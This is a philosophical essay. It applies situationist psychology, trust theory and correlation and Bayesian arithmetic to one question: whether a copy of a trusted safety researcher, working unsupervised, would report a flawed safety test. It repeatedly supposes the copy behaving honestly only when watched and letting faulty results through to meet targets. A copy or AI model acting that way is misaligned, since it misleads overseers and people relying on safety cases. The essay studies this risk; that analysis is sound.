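Milgram's participants may have been compassionate people who thought they owed something to the experimenter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the view that one virtue (here, obedience) outweighed another (compassion), perhaps mistakenly. Similarly, participants in the "Lady in Distress" experiment may have trusted the stranger who sat still. A more modest version of the view holds only that Doris and Harman have not ruled out such explanations.

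A situationist can accept the description and deny that it shows the participants were compassionate. Doris suggests that misguided feelings of obligation, or perhaps intimidation, overrode their concern for the victim. But a robust virtue ought to withstand such pressures. *Character and Consistency* gives the parallel example of a person whose shyness always keeps him from acting on his friendliness. He may be friendly in some sense, but anyone who calls him friendly bears the burden of proof.

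The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver explain the results by embarrassment, which is less flattering to the participants than a clash of virtues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that the prospect of embarrassment confused and inhibited people in these experiments, and that people do not realize how strongly it motivates them. R's copy, working alone, might be readier to raise an alarm because it would have no calm companion to make it feel foolish for doing so. But it would also have no colleagues watching, and the fear of looking dishonest in front of colleagues may have helped to keep R honest.

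On the competing-virtues account, the laboratory could have a copy with excellent motives and still not know which it would act on when they conflict. Diligence and loyalty to an employer are also virtues, and they could lead the copy to accept the flawed test to meet its targets. R's old laboratory rewarded openness, so her record may contain few occasions when she had much to lose by being open.

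### The few who are virtuous

Many defenders of Aristotle see no need to explain the experiments away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their most common reply is that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle both believed. If virtue is rare, we should expect most people to behave badly in some experiments.

Kupperman repeats a story from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. When researchers ran Milgram's experiment at Princeton, one student walked out at the start, and the same man later exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The story is second-hand, and nobody would have repeated it if the student had gone on to behave badly. But evidence of one person resisting pressure in two very different settings is the kind that would help answer the question.

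Doris grants that the experiments are consistent with a few people being truly virtuous. But he thinks this concession makes Aristotelian ethics much less appealing, since its defenders have usually claimed to describe how people with the right upbringing develop and why they act as they do. This is a serious objection to a general theory of human character, but it matters much less to the laboratory, which needs only one truly virtuous person and could copy her as often as it liked.

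It is hard for the laboratory to know that it has found her. In Plato's *Republic*, a ring makes its wearer invisible, and one speaker suggests that nobody who had it would remain virtuous. Kupperman also recalls a man later in the book who has lived virtuously in a well-regulated community, but only out of habit, and who chooses to be a tyrant when he gets to pick his next life. Kupperman argues that someone who behaves well in familiar situations mainly to win approval and fit in may be very unreliable where the right choice does not bring approval. R was vetted in a well-regulated community, but her copy would have something like the ring's power to let its wearer act unseen.

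*In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* explains that if the vast majority of people lack global traits, there is little hope of ascribing such traits accurately. The rarer virtue is, the more likely it is that someone with a good record simply faced few situations that tested it. R may be one of the few who have it, but the laboratory can rely on this only if her vetting included situations in which most people would have failed.

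### How much influence character has

In *Character Trouble*, Doris tries to make his case less dependent on particular experiments. D'Cruz reports that Doris now calls himself a character skeptic and claims that character influences conduct less, and circumstances influence it more, than we should expect if people had robust traits. Doris bases this partly on what he calls the Lotta-Little Principle, according to which many factors usually contribute to a complex psychological outcome and few have a large effect individually.

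Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, examines the statistical side of this argument. A correlation coefficient, *r*, is 0 when two measurements have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. Correlations between personality and behavior across situations are typically no higher than 0.3. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.3 is a medium effect, large enough for a reasonably observant person to see. Doris thinks robust traits would have to produce much larger correlations.

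D'Cruz doubts that this is a serious problem for every trait. Someone who helps strangers often enough has a good "batting average", even if many small factors affect whether she helps on a given day. He concedes that an average isn't good enough when helping is morally required. It also isn't good enough when R's copy vouches for a test, since one bad result can mislead everyone who relies on the safety case. Averages are also easier to predict than single acts. The psychologist Seymour Epstein defended traits by pointing to trends over many observations, but Doris notes that even he called predicting a particular act in a particular situation "usually hopeless".

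D'Cruz also objects that much of the evidence comes from one-off encounters with strangers. Very few people obeyed in a version of Milgram's experiment where the two participants had known each other for at least two years. This is an encouraging sign of how people treat their friends, but most people a flawed safety case could harm would be strangers to the copy.

Romero finds Doris's updated view largely persuasive but rejects Doris's use of Cohen's labels. Cohen based them on intuition and invited researchers to avoid them where possible. A correlation of 0.1 can be very important, for instance if it describes an intervention that reliably reduces suicides. Whether people can see a correlation is also a poor standard, because people shown scatterplots perceive little correlation below about 0.2 and severely underestimate correlations between 0.2 and 0.6.

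Romero thinks Doris has a better argument, which rests on the gap between what people expect and what happens. Milgram's experiment is the clearest example. Doris reports that when Milgram asked people how far they would go themselves, their average answer was around 150 volts and nobody gave an answer above 300. They predicted that at most 1 or 2% of participants would go to 450 volts, but 65% did.

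However, Romero knows of no comparable figures for how much influence people expect character to have, so that half of the argument remains unmeasured. He adds that if most effects in psychology are modest, it is hard to maintain that situations have disproportionately large ones. In *Agency Trouble*, which is mainly about Doris's account of agency, Mason (2025) also speculates that the evidence may be less compelling than Doris thinks.

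If the gap is real, R's employers probably share the mistaken expectations. They may feel sure that someone so scrupulous would never let a flawed result through, much as the people Milgram asked felt sure they themselves would stop early.

### Mixed traits

Most people could lack both virtues and vices and still have global traits. The philosopher Christian Miller argues that they have mixed traits, which are neither good enough to count as virtues nor bad enough to count as vices. Each consists of some morally positive dispositions and some negative ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mixed trait about honesty might combine a wish to see oneself as honest with a readiness to tell lies that seem small. That would fit the disguised lies that some people told in the die-rolling games.

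Miller agrees with Doris that most people are not virtuous, so they disagree mainly about how broad people's traits are. Doris suspects that even a list of 100 traits would be too short to cover the many narrow dispositions a person is likely to show over a lifetime.

A mixed trait would be more useful to the laboratory than a local one because it would carry over to the copy's work, though its bad parts would carry over too. R might want her results to be right and also hate to look slow. Among colleagues who rerun everything, she would usually put being right first, since being wrong in public is worse than being late. The copy could stay fast by accepting the flawed test, and nobody would find out. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* cites Miller's theory as a source of doubt about whether people can judge character reliably. R's case suggests one reason for that doubt, which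 is that a mixed trait looks like a virtue wherever only its good side shows.

### If-then profiles

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) made him the best-known situationist in psychology, but he later complained that readers took it to mean that people show no consistency. With Yuichi Shoda and others, he developed a model in which each person has a stable *if-then profile*, a pattern in how their behavior varies from one kind of situation to another.

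The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a personality in this model as a lasting structure of expectations, desires, goals and ways of interpreting events. Features of a situation activate some of these, which activate others and lead to behavior. At a summer treatment camp, Mischel and his colleagues compared children's aggression when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them and when an adult warned them. One child, unlike another, was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him. The children tended to behave differently from one situation to the next, but each had a distinctive pattern.

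The features of a situation that count are those that matter to the person. Someone might respond defensively to criticism both at the office and at a bowling alley because the two situations seem alike to him, even if they seem very different to an observer.

R's record fits at least two profiles:

| R's profile | What she did in her old laboratory | What her copy would do with the flawed test |
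|---|---|---|
| If a fault could mislead people, report it | Reported faults | Report the fault |
| If colleagues are likely to find a fault, report it | Reported faults | Accept the result |

In an open laboratory, both conditions usually hold at the same time, so ten years of observation might not show which profile a person has. Mischel and Shoda wrote that "when the if changes, so will the then", even if the personality remains unchanged. A perfect copy with the second profile would therefore accept the flawed test.

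Doris and Harman could accept much of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the model is compatible with purely local traits and gives no reason to think that most people's traits are virtues. The psychologist John Johnson complained that it merely relabels the desires, beliefs and abilities that common sense already recognizes. He may be right, but the laboratory doesn't need a new theory of personality if it can find out which features of R's old situation she was responding to. Asking her may not settle this. If Sabini and Silver are right about embarrassment, she could have spent ten years avoiding it without knowing how much it influenced her.

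## Can anyone be trusted if conduct depends on circumstances?

R's colleagues trusted her for ten years without knowing exactly what kept her honest. Most trust is like this, and situationism seems to threaten it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, D'Cruz (2015) grants for the sake of argument that situationists are right that people are rarely consistent, and considers what living by that belief would be like. He concludes that a thorough situationist could rely on other people but could not trust them.

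He uses this to challenge Doris's claim that ethics could give up the idea of character and otherwise stay much the same. He doesn't offer it as a refutation of situationism, since a theory of human behavior can be true and still have unwelcome consequences.

### From hedging to the loss of trust

D'Cruz describes trusting someone as making oneself vulnerable to her while being optimistic about her competence and commitment to do what she is trusted to do. Part of this vulnerability is to betrayal. A person whose friend reveals a secret feels wronged, not just disappointed as a driver is when a car breaks down.

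Hedging means giving something up to protect oneself in case things go badly, and people hedge against each other. In one of D'Cruz's examples, Carmen would value Josephine's advice about a job offer but isn't sure Josephine will be discreet after a few glasses of wine. She asks another friend instead, although she values his opinion less.

Situationism gives people a reason to hedge almost everywhere. If small changes in circumstances can alter what someone does, and nobody can tell in advance which changes will, it is risky to rely on that person without a backup. Doris even recommends hedging against oneself. He advises declining a dinner invitation from a flirtatious colleague, because sincerely valuing fidelity may not be enough to keep someone faithful after a few drinks.

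In D'Cruz's main example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests her famous macaroons, and Seth promises her not to touch the last few in the refrigerator. On the way home she buys ice cream in case he eats them. D'Cruz takes this as a good sign that she does not trust him, because she must doubt either his willpower or how much he cares about keeping his word.

If Ingrid hedges like this with everyone, she trusts no one. She can still rely on Seth the way she relies on the refrigerator, and be disappointed if he fails her. But she has no grounds to feel betrayed, since she never believed he had a disposition that could withstand temptation.

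*Promises and Consistency* (2017), which D'Cruz wrote with Rachel Cohon, extends the argument to the person who makes a promise. They argue that anyone who believes that people in general lack consistency cannot make a promise in good faith. If Seth were a situationist, he could not honestly promise to leave the macaroons alone.

### Whether hedging rules out trust

Buying the ice cream is weaker evidence of distrust than D'Cruz suggests. Ingrid might trust Seth and buy it anyway, because it is cheap and a dinner party without dessert would embarrass her. D'Cruz himself observes that people hedge more when more is at stake, and higher stakes need not lower anyone's opinion of Seth. Similarly, R's colleagues reran everyone's experiments, so rerunning hers was no sign that they suspected her.

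But precautions do reduce how much trust a relationship needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that, perhaps beyond some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust him. By that standard, R's old laboratory trusted her less than her reputation implies, since it relied mostly on results that somebody had checked, whereas whoever employs her copy would be accepting unchecked ones.

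D'Cruz's claim that nobody can foresee what will upset a person's conduct is also doubtful. He imagines that Seth might fail because of his glucose level, or because one of the guests reminds him of his mother. No one could list every such condition beforehand, so on this view Ingrid could not trust Seth even about macaroons. The claim draws on studies in which people behaved differently after finding a dime, smelling baked bread or hearing a lawn mower. But the dime result has replicated poorly, and the effects that have held up best involve things people can notice. If these are the main dangers, Ingrid can trust Seth, with a few exceptions she could name. D'Cruz accepts that trust can have such exceptions, as when someone trusts a friend to be discreet unless he has been drinking.

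D'Cruz considers the reply that situationists could describe local traits more broadly, so that people would know the traits' limits in advance, but he thinks this would remove much of what makes situationism distinctive. Even if he is right, that is a problem only for those who want to defend a distinctive theory. Someone deciding whom to trust can accept the milder version, which also fits the experiments better. D'Cruz's other warning, that people cannot always avoid the situations in which a local trait fails, is more serious for R's copy. If R is careless when she works alone, her copy cannot avoid the danger, because its job is to work alone.

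D'Cruz gives an example of a babysitter that does not depend on trivial influences. Suppose parents believe their babysitter would neglect their child if her friends came to visit, but the friends live in a faraway country. The parents can confidently predict that the child will be safe. D'Cruz denies that they trust her, because trusting someone includes expecting her to behave well whatever changes, unless the change would excuse a failure. Having an aneurysm would excuse the babysitter for neglecting the child, but a visit from friends would not, even if the two were equally unlikely.

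R's colleagues could have been in the same position as these parents. If they had thought she would hide mistakes whenever nobody was checking, but knew that somebody always checked, they could have predicted ten years of good conduct without trusting her. Her copy works with nobody checking, a situation her colleagues could ignore.

A laboratory might answer that it needs only accurate predictions, and that it does not matter whether it is entitled to feel betrayed afterwards. This is partly right, because a laboratory lacks one reason that people have to prefer trust to reliance. In an example that D'Cruz borrows from Richard Holton, a beginner at rock climbing takes a friend's hand rather than an equally reliable rope, because trusting the friend brings them closer. But the laboratory cannot predict the copy's conduct just by assuming that the past will repeat itself, because the copy's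 situation is new. It needs to know how R would respond to the change, and the parents would need to know the same about the babysitter before they could trust her.

### Trust in a particular matter

A situationist can reply that a local trait is enough for trust, since trust is usually limited to particular matters. D'Cruz calls trust that relies only on local traits "s-trust" and rejects it as a substitute for real trust. He accepts that one may trust a person in professional matters and not in romantic ones, but he objects that even a narrow area of life contains many kinds of situation, and a trustworthy person has to cope with more than one of them. How many kinds the person must cope with depends partly on what trustworthiness is.

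Jones holds that a trustworthy person must respond to being counted on. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she speaks of domains rather than single actions because she thinks even basic trustworthiness has a certain breadth. She denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, and illustrates this with a spy inside a genocidal army. The army counts on him to advance its cause and the liberation army counts on him to help stop it, so he can be trustworthy to one side only by being untrustworthy to the other. Honesty doesn't conflict with itself in this way, because it never requires a lie, even if justice sometimes does.

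R's copy could face a milder version of the spy's problem. Its managers rely on it for output, while the people an unsafe system could harm rely on its tests being sound.

Katherine Hawley requires less than Jones does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that people are trustworthy in some specific respect if they act in line with their commitments, whatever their motive. If her partner came to rely on her to cook every night, he would have no right to feel betrayed when she stopped, because she never committed to cooking. On this account, R was trustworthy in her old job if she did what she had committed to do, even if only to avoid embarrassment.

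That makes it easy for a local trait to count as trustworthiness, but it gives the copy's employer little basis for predicting the copy's conduct. Commitments can be implicit or unwelcome, and such commitments may not reveal much about what a person will do. The copy might never have agreed to its job, and nobody may have told it whether its duty is to redo a faulty test or to deliver on time.

Andrew Kirton objects to Hawley with the example of an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship had sunk, while the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. People might similarly trust R's copy to miss its targets when a test needs redoing. If it met every target instead, they could reasonably feel let down, even though it had kept all its commitments to the laboratory.

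Nancy Nyquist Potter treats trustworthiness as a virtue in Aristotle's sense. She separates specific trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships, from full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy toward everyone. A fully trustworthy person's character makes her reliable in looking after whatever others entrust to her, and she does neither too little nor too much. Jones objects that if trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, yet people in the spy's position have to be untrustworthy to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies for Potter, and both seem defensible. She could say that the spy merely disappoints the army's trust, or that he is untrustworthy only in the specific sense.

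Full trustworthiness is a global trait, so the situationist evidence applies directly to it. People can have specific trustworthiness, as Jones or Hawley understands it, even if they have only local traits. But the laboratory could truthfully call R trustworthy in this specific sense and still have learned nothing about how she would behave in her copy's job. Full trustworthiness would cover that job, but her record does not establish that she has it.

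Local trust in R covers the kind of work in which people observed her. Whether it also covers the copy's work depends on how alike the two kinds of work are. R's skill at spotting a faulty test should carry over fairly well because the subject is the same, but her willingness to report the fault may not, because the conditions are different. D'Cruz mentions a colleague who is always punctual for department meetings but might not be when he drives your children to day care, even though both require arriving on time. Calling R trustworthy "in safety research" therefore doesn't settle whether the copy can be trusted to report faults, because that phrase describes her subject and omits the conditions she worked in.

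R could help to settle this. Jones describes a richer form of trustworthiness, in which a person knows the limits of her competence and signals them to others. If R had it, she would warn the laboratory that she has never worked alone at such speed and can't vouch for how she would do. The warning would be evidence of her trustworthiness, but also a reason not to rely on the copy yet.

### Character that depends on other people

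Merritt accepts that good character may need support from other people. According to D'Cruz, she thinks people must give up the idea that character can keep their conduct consistent unaided. She holds that relationships and institutions make a "sustaining social contribution", and that people can hope at most to behave steadily where others expect it of them. So they should take an active interest in the company they keep.

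Someone who needs such support may be trustworthy, or may only be in favorable circumstances. Needing some support can't rule out being trustworthy, or hardly anyone would be. Jones thinks that people become trustworthy through their early dealings with others and remain so partly through later ones.

Whether R was trustworthy depends on how her colleagues' support worked. If they kept her aware that people were relying on her results, they helped her respond to the right reason, and she was trustworthy, although she needed their help to remain so. If they instead made it too risky to hide a mistake, she was responding to the risk, like Jones's frightened person, and was well placed rather than trustworthy.

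R's copy might become careless when working alone. If R needed reminders, the copy's standards would probably slip gradually as the reminders faded, but if she needed the threat of exposure, they could slip the first time nobody was checking.

Philip Pettit describes an intermediate case, in which trusting people can make them reliable because they want the good opinion of those who trust them. D'Cruz thinks such conduct would deserve no gratitude, but a laboratory could use a reliable copy whether or not it deserved gratitude. The bigger difficulty is that, as Jones points out, a person's desire for esteem is only loosely connected to what others are counting on her to do. The connection would be even looser for the copy, since nobody would think less of it for passing over a fault they never heard about.

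Bock (2025), in *Virtue ethics and situationism*, draws on the work of therapists and on Stoics such as Epictetus to propose a kind of virtue he defines as self-sustained proper deliberation. If R deliberated in this way, a faithful copy of her might continue to do so in isolation. We can't tell from her record whether she did, because she always had support.

### Whether doubt makes people less trustworthy

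If trustworthiness depends partly on other people's expectations, lowering those expectations might weaken it. D'Cruz ends with a similar suggestion, which he calls speculative. A trustworthy person gives high priority to the thought that someone is counting on her, and that thought is less urgent when she knows the other person has a backup plan. If Seth knows about the ice cream, eating the macaroons will seem less serious. D'Cruz also thinks that as people lose faith in their ability to do what others trust them to do, they become less committed to doing it, so believing in situationism could help make it true.

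He cites no experiment that tests this, and self-doubt could also have the opposite effect. The person who takes Doris's advice about dinner stays faithful because he doubts himself. If R suspected that she cut corners when alone, she might ask for a reviewer, which she would not think to do if she were more confident. Not every precaution conveys distrust, either. D'Cruz gives the example of an honest customer who resents a shopkeeper's undeserved suspicion, but routine checks on everyone's work don't give anyone that reason for resentment.

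His reasoning also implies that R's copy might be more careful than R was, if she reported faults because others were counting on her. No one is there to catch the copy's errors, so the people who depend on its tests count on it more heavily than anyone counted on R.

### R in a new job

If the laboratory asked R herself to work alone and scored her on output, instead of making a copy, almost every argument above would apply to her unchanged. Employers face the same uncertainty whenever they promote someone to a job with less supervision. Situationism therefore gives them no special reason to distrust copies.

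Copying does add some difficulties. R could turn the job down, ask for a colleague, or leave if she noticed her standards slipping. Merritt's advice to take an active interest in the company one keeps depends on having some of this freedom, which a copy may not have. R would also make her own commitments to a new employer, whereas her copy might have only R's memories of making promises to the old one. There is also the question of whether the copy is faithful to R, which does not arise when R takes the job herself.

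## What does a good record predict about conduct in a new situation?

If a laboratory offered R the solitary job, it would have to predict her conduct there from ten years of conduct in a different setting. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how well such predictions work. The correlations they have found can be used to estimate roughly how well a record like hers predicts conduct in a new setting.

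### The dispute over a low ceiling

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30. He claimed that researchers persistently found correlations of this size between personality questionnaires and almost any behavior measured by other means. According to Funder's *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009), Nisbett later raised the supposed upper limit to 0.40. Situationists made a similar claim about the correlation between people's behavior in one situation and their behavior in another, and concluded that traits were too weak to matter.

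David Funder, a prominent defender of traits, replies that even a correlation of 0.40 is not small. In W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, which comes from his textbook, he converts correlations into rates of correct prediction. If half of a group will behave a certain way and half will not, guesses are right 50% of the time. The method he uses adds half the correlation to that rate, so a correlation of 0.40 makes about 70% of predictions correct, and 0.20 about 60%. An employer choosing people for an expensive training program could save money at 70%, but a laboratory that relied on R's copy to catch faulty tests would need predictions that are right far more often.

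In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer applied the same measure to the situationists' evidence. They converted the results of classic experiments to correlations, and none was much above 0.40. Helping correlated at −0.39 with hurry and at −0.38 with the number of bystanders. In Milgram's research, obedience correlated at 0.42 with the victim's isolation and at 0.36 with the closeness of the authority. A later review by Richard and colleagues put the typical effect in social psychology experiments at 0.21. By this measure, traits predict behavior about as well as circumstances do.

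This is a good answer to anyone who thinks traits are negligible, but circumstances still matter. By Funder's own method, a correlation of 0.40 could mean that 70% of people behave well in one condition and 30% in another. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris rejects Funder and Ozer's suggestion that situationists often expect correlations close to 1, and says he knows of none who do. Psychologists now argue about this less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very few of them would still accept what the situationist movement claimed in the 1970s, and Funder considers it settled that traits are real.

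Even with a high correlation, the laboratory could not tell how often R would report faults in the new setting, because correlations describe how people compare with one another. Funder points out that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative person in line at a government office, although almost everyone talks less there. He calls this relative consistency. If working alone halved the share of faults that each researcher reported, the correlation between the two settings would be 1. R might still be the most careful researcher, but if she used to report every fault, she would now report half of them.

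### Averages and single acts

In 1979 Epstein defended traits by using them to predict a person's average behavior instead of single acts. A person's assertiveness varies with the occasion, but over many occasions the variations tend to cancel out, so her average is much easier to predict than what she does at any particular moment. Funder adds that someone choosing an employee or a roommate mostly wants to know how the person will act in general. That is true of most jobs, but a laboratory relying on R's copy also needs to know how it will make particular decisions.

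Diener and Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* found Epstein's pattern in everyday life. They collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent from one situation to another, but people's average levels tended to be stable and consistent. The reports concerned feelings, so they are only indirect evidence about conduct. People who responded similarly in two kinds of situation were also more likely than others to do so in other kinds. This result may be more useful to the laboratory, because if R had behaved similarly in two very different settings, that would be some reason to expect the same behavior in a third.

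William Fleeson combines the two sides of the dispute by treating a trait as a distribution of behavior. On his account, a full description of a sociable person includes her average sociability, how much it varies, and whether it varies more in one direction. According to *How Stable, Really?*, he and Patrick Gallagher analyzed studies in which people repeatedly rated their behavior over the previous half hour. The ratings varied more within a person than between people, and the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". People's scores on trait questionnaires still predicted their overall levels of behavior.

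If R's carefulness varies along a distribution, her record gives a good estimate of the average. A lapse that ruins a safety case would come from the extreme low end, where even ten years of work may contain few examples. The distribution could also shift when she changes jobs.

More recent figures support traits more strongly than Mischel's did. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a 2026 study that followed people in their ordinary lives, reports the share of variation in momentary personality states that came from differences between people, which ranged from 0.48 for extraversion to 0.58 for agreeableness. Each share can be read as the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen occasions in the same person's life, and all are well above Mischel's 0.30. But these figures don't measure honest conduct, and people's ordinary lives repeat many of the same situations.

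An if-then profile describes how a person's behavior changes with her situation, which is harder to measure than her general level of a trait. Funder cites a 2008 analysis by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff in which the stability of people's general dispositions was about 0.80, while the stability of their individual patterns across situations was about 0.30. Part of the reason is that researchers find the pattern by subtracting a person's general level from her behavior, and what remains contains a lot of random error. The laboratory can therefore learn how careful R generally is much more easily than whether she is careful only because colleagues are likely to check.

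### The same people in several tests of honesty

How well a record of honesty predicts conduct in a new situation depends on how strongly honesty in one situation correlates with honesty in another. Researchers can measure this correlation only by testing the same people more than once, which most of the famous experiments on helping and obedience did not do.

The largest test is also the most favorable to character. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured dishonesty three times in 1,916 people, with up to three years between measurements. Participants could gain by lying, and no lie could incriminate them. The researchers varied the task and the size and type of incentive, so that lying sometimes earned money and sometimes spared people tedious work. Using a new statistical model, they found that dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases. Both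 dishonesty and its consistency were related to personality traits, including Honesty-Humility.

Honesty persisted across these different tasks and rewards, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is specific to each situation. However, nobody could prove that a participant had lied in any of the situations, and this is the similarity that matters most for R's copy. *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) accordingly describes the finding as being about people who lie again "in similar situations". This research would justify a fairly confident prediction if R had resisted temptation in private in the laboratory, but her record comes from work that colleagues checked.

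Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, used tasks that differed more. They paid 63 students to find differences between pairs of pictures, some of which were identical, to throw balls into a bucket, and to hold a chin-up for as long as possible. The students reported their own results. They believed they were alone during the two physical tasks, but a hidden camera recorded their actual results. Eight students (13%) were honest in all three tasks, 28 cheated in one, 17 in two, and 10 in all three.

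Leisge and colleagues conclude that dishonesty was relatively stable across the tasks, but their evidence for this is weak. They found that the students' variability was not significantly greater than a small threshold, but in a group this small, that result cannot establish stability. The counts also look much like chance. If cheating in one task were unrelated to cheating in another, about six to nine students would have been honest throughout and about seven to ten would have cheated every time. (The ranges are wide because the paper's totals for tasks and for students do not quite agree.) In their statistical model of how much each student exaggerated, differences between students account for about 24% of the variation, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 between one task and another.

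Several other studies give correlations directly, though they compare quite different things:

- In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people first did a task in which following an arbitrary rule cost them money. About a week later they reported die rolls. Those who had followed the rule more often claimed lower numbers, with a correlation of −0.29.
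- *What Deters Crime?* compared cheating in a die task with how likely people said they were to commit seven illegal acts. Across five countries the correlation was 0.08. It was 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States, where students accounted for the result, and not significant in China, Colombia or Portugal.
- *Profiling nursing students' dishonest behaviour* found a correlation of 0.39 between dishonesty in the classroom and in clinical work among 446 students.

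The nursing study comes closest to R's change of job, since it compares two settings within one profession. But it relied on questionnaires, and students who freely admit misconduct in one setting will tend to admit it in the other, which could inflate the correlation. Evidence is mixed on whether cheating in the laboratory predicts cheating outside it. Some of the studies that Abeler and colleagues cite found a good correlation, while other researchers have found a weak one or none.

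Most of these figures probably understate how consistent people are. One die roll is a poor measure of a person's honesty, because an honest participant will sometimes roll the most profitable number and a liar will sometimes have no need to lie. This random error lowers correlations, so a correlation of 0.2 between two single acts is a cautious starting point, and it makes sense to try higher values too.

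### From 25 observations to one new case

Suppose psychologists score many people's conduct in many situations and rescale the scores so that those in each situation have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between scores in any two situations. How well does a person's average score over *n* situations predict her score in one new situation?

1. The sum of the *n* scores has a variance of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*, because each score contributes 1 and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, which is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.
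2. The average has a covariance of *r* with the score in the new situation, since each of the *n* scores does.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The new score has a standard deviation of 1, so the answer is *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2 and *n* is 25, the correlation is 0.2 × 5 / √5.8, or about 0.42. More observations hardly help, because the correlation approaches but never exceeds √*r*, which is about 0.45. But the same 25 situations predict a person's average over 25 other situations very well, with a correlation of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), or about 0.86.

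| Correlation between two single situations | 25 situations predicting one new one | Upper limit for one new one | 25 situations predicting the average of 25 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right. With *r* at 0.2, suppose that R's average over 25 situations is two standard deviations above that of other researchers. If scores follow a normal distribution, this puts her in about the top 2%, and her chance of doing worse than the average researcher is about 1 in 3,000 across 25 further situations and about 18% in one new situation. Her record is a much better guide to how she will behave overall than to what she will do on the day she finds the faulty test.

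The calculation assumes that the new situation resembles R's old ones as much as they resemble one another, which favors her record. Her 25 situations all come from one laboratory, so they may correlate more strongly with each other than with solitary work. If they correlate at 0.5 among themselves but at only 0.2 with the new job, her average correlates with her conduct there at about 0.28, and further years in the same laboratory would barely raise that figure. Those years would make the estimate of her conduct in the laboratory more precise, which could easily give her employer too much confidence about the new job.

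### Ordinary work and work under pressure

The formula treats conduct as a matter of degree, but R's copy will either report the fault or let it through. An example with invented numbers fits that choice better. Suppose that 30% of the candidates for a job are robust. They behave well on 99.5% of ordinary occasions and 90% of occasions under pressure. The other 70% behave well on 99% of ordinary occasions but only 30% of occasions under pressure.

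Before any vetting, the chance that a random candidate will behave well under pressure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.48. Now the laboratory watches a candidate on 100 ordinary occasions and sees nothing wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

1. A robust candidate would have such a clean record with probability 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.606. For any other candidate, the probability is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.366.
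2. Multiplying these by the share of each group gives 0.3 × 0.606 = 0.182 and 0.7 × 0.366 = 0.256.
3. The probability that this candidate is robust is therefore 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.256), or about 0.415.
4. Her chance of behaving well under pressure is 0.415 × 0.9 + 0.585 × 0.3, or about 0.55.

So 100 clean observations raise her estimated chance of behaving well under pressure only from 0.48 to 0.55. If the laboratory had instead seen her behave well once under pressure, the probability that she is robust would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 0.56, and her chance of doing so again would be about 0.64. The observation under pressure is stronger evidence because robust candidates are three times as likely as the others to behave well under pressure, but only about 1.005 times as likely to do so on an ordinary occasion. About 218 clean ordinary observations would provide as much evidence as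 one good one under pressure.

This is the arithmetic behind Doris's point about diagnostic situations, but the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Before vetting | After clean ordinary record | After one clean observation under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 5% of candidates are robust | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
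| 60% of candidates are robust | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Others behave well on 80% of occasions under pressure | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Others behave well on 95% of ordinary occasions | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| The ordinary record covers 1,000 occasions | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

If pressure makes little difference to people, neither kind of vetting matters much, because almost everyone would probably behave well anyway. If robust people are very rare, neither kind is enough. The last two rows matter most for R because they show an ordinary record being worth far more than one observation under pressure. This could happen if people who would fail under pressure are also noticeably careless in everyday work, as they may be, since requiring a long clean record would then screen out most of them.

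R's ten years surely include more than 100 occasions on which she could have hidden something. But a long record helps only if people who would fail under pressure also slip more often in ordinary work than people who wouldn't, and if someone notices when they do. In an open laboratory, the risk of exposure may keep both groups almost equally honest. If everyone slipped a tenth as often as in the original example, 1,000 clean occasions would be only as informative as 100 are in that example. If both groups behaved equally well in ordinary work, the estimate would stay at 0.48 however long her record was.

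The example also favors character by assuming that a robust candidate resists every kind of pressure equally well. A situationist would expect that someone who stands up to an angry manager might still give way to a deadline when she is alone. The more the pressure in her record differs from the pressure in the new job, the less the figure of 0.64 applies.

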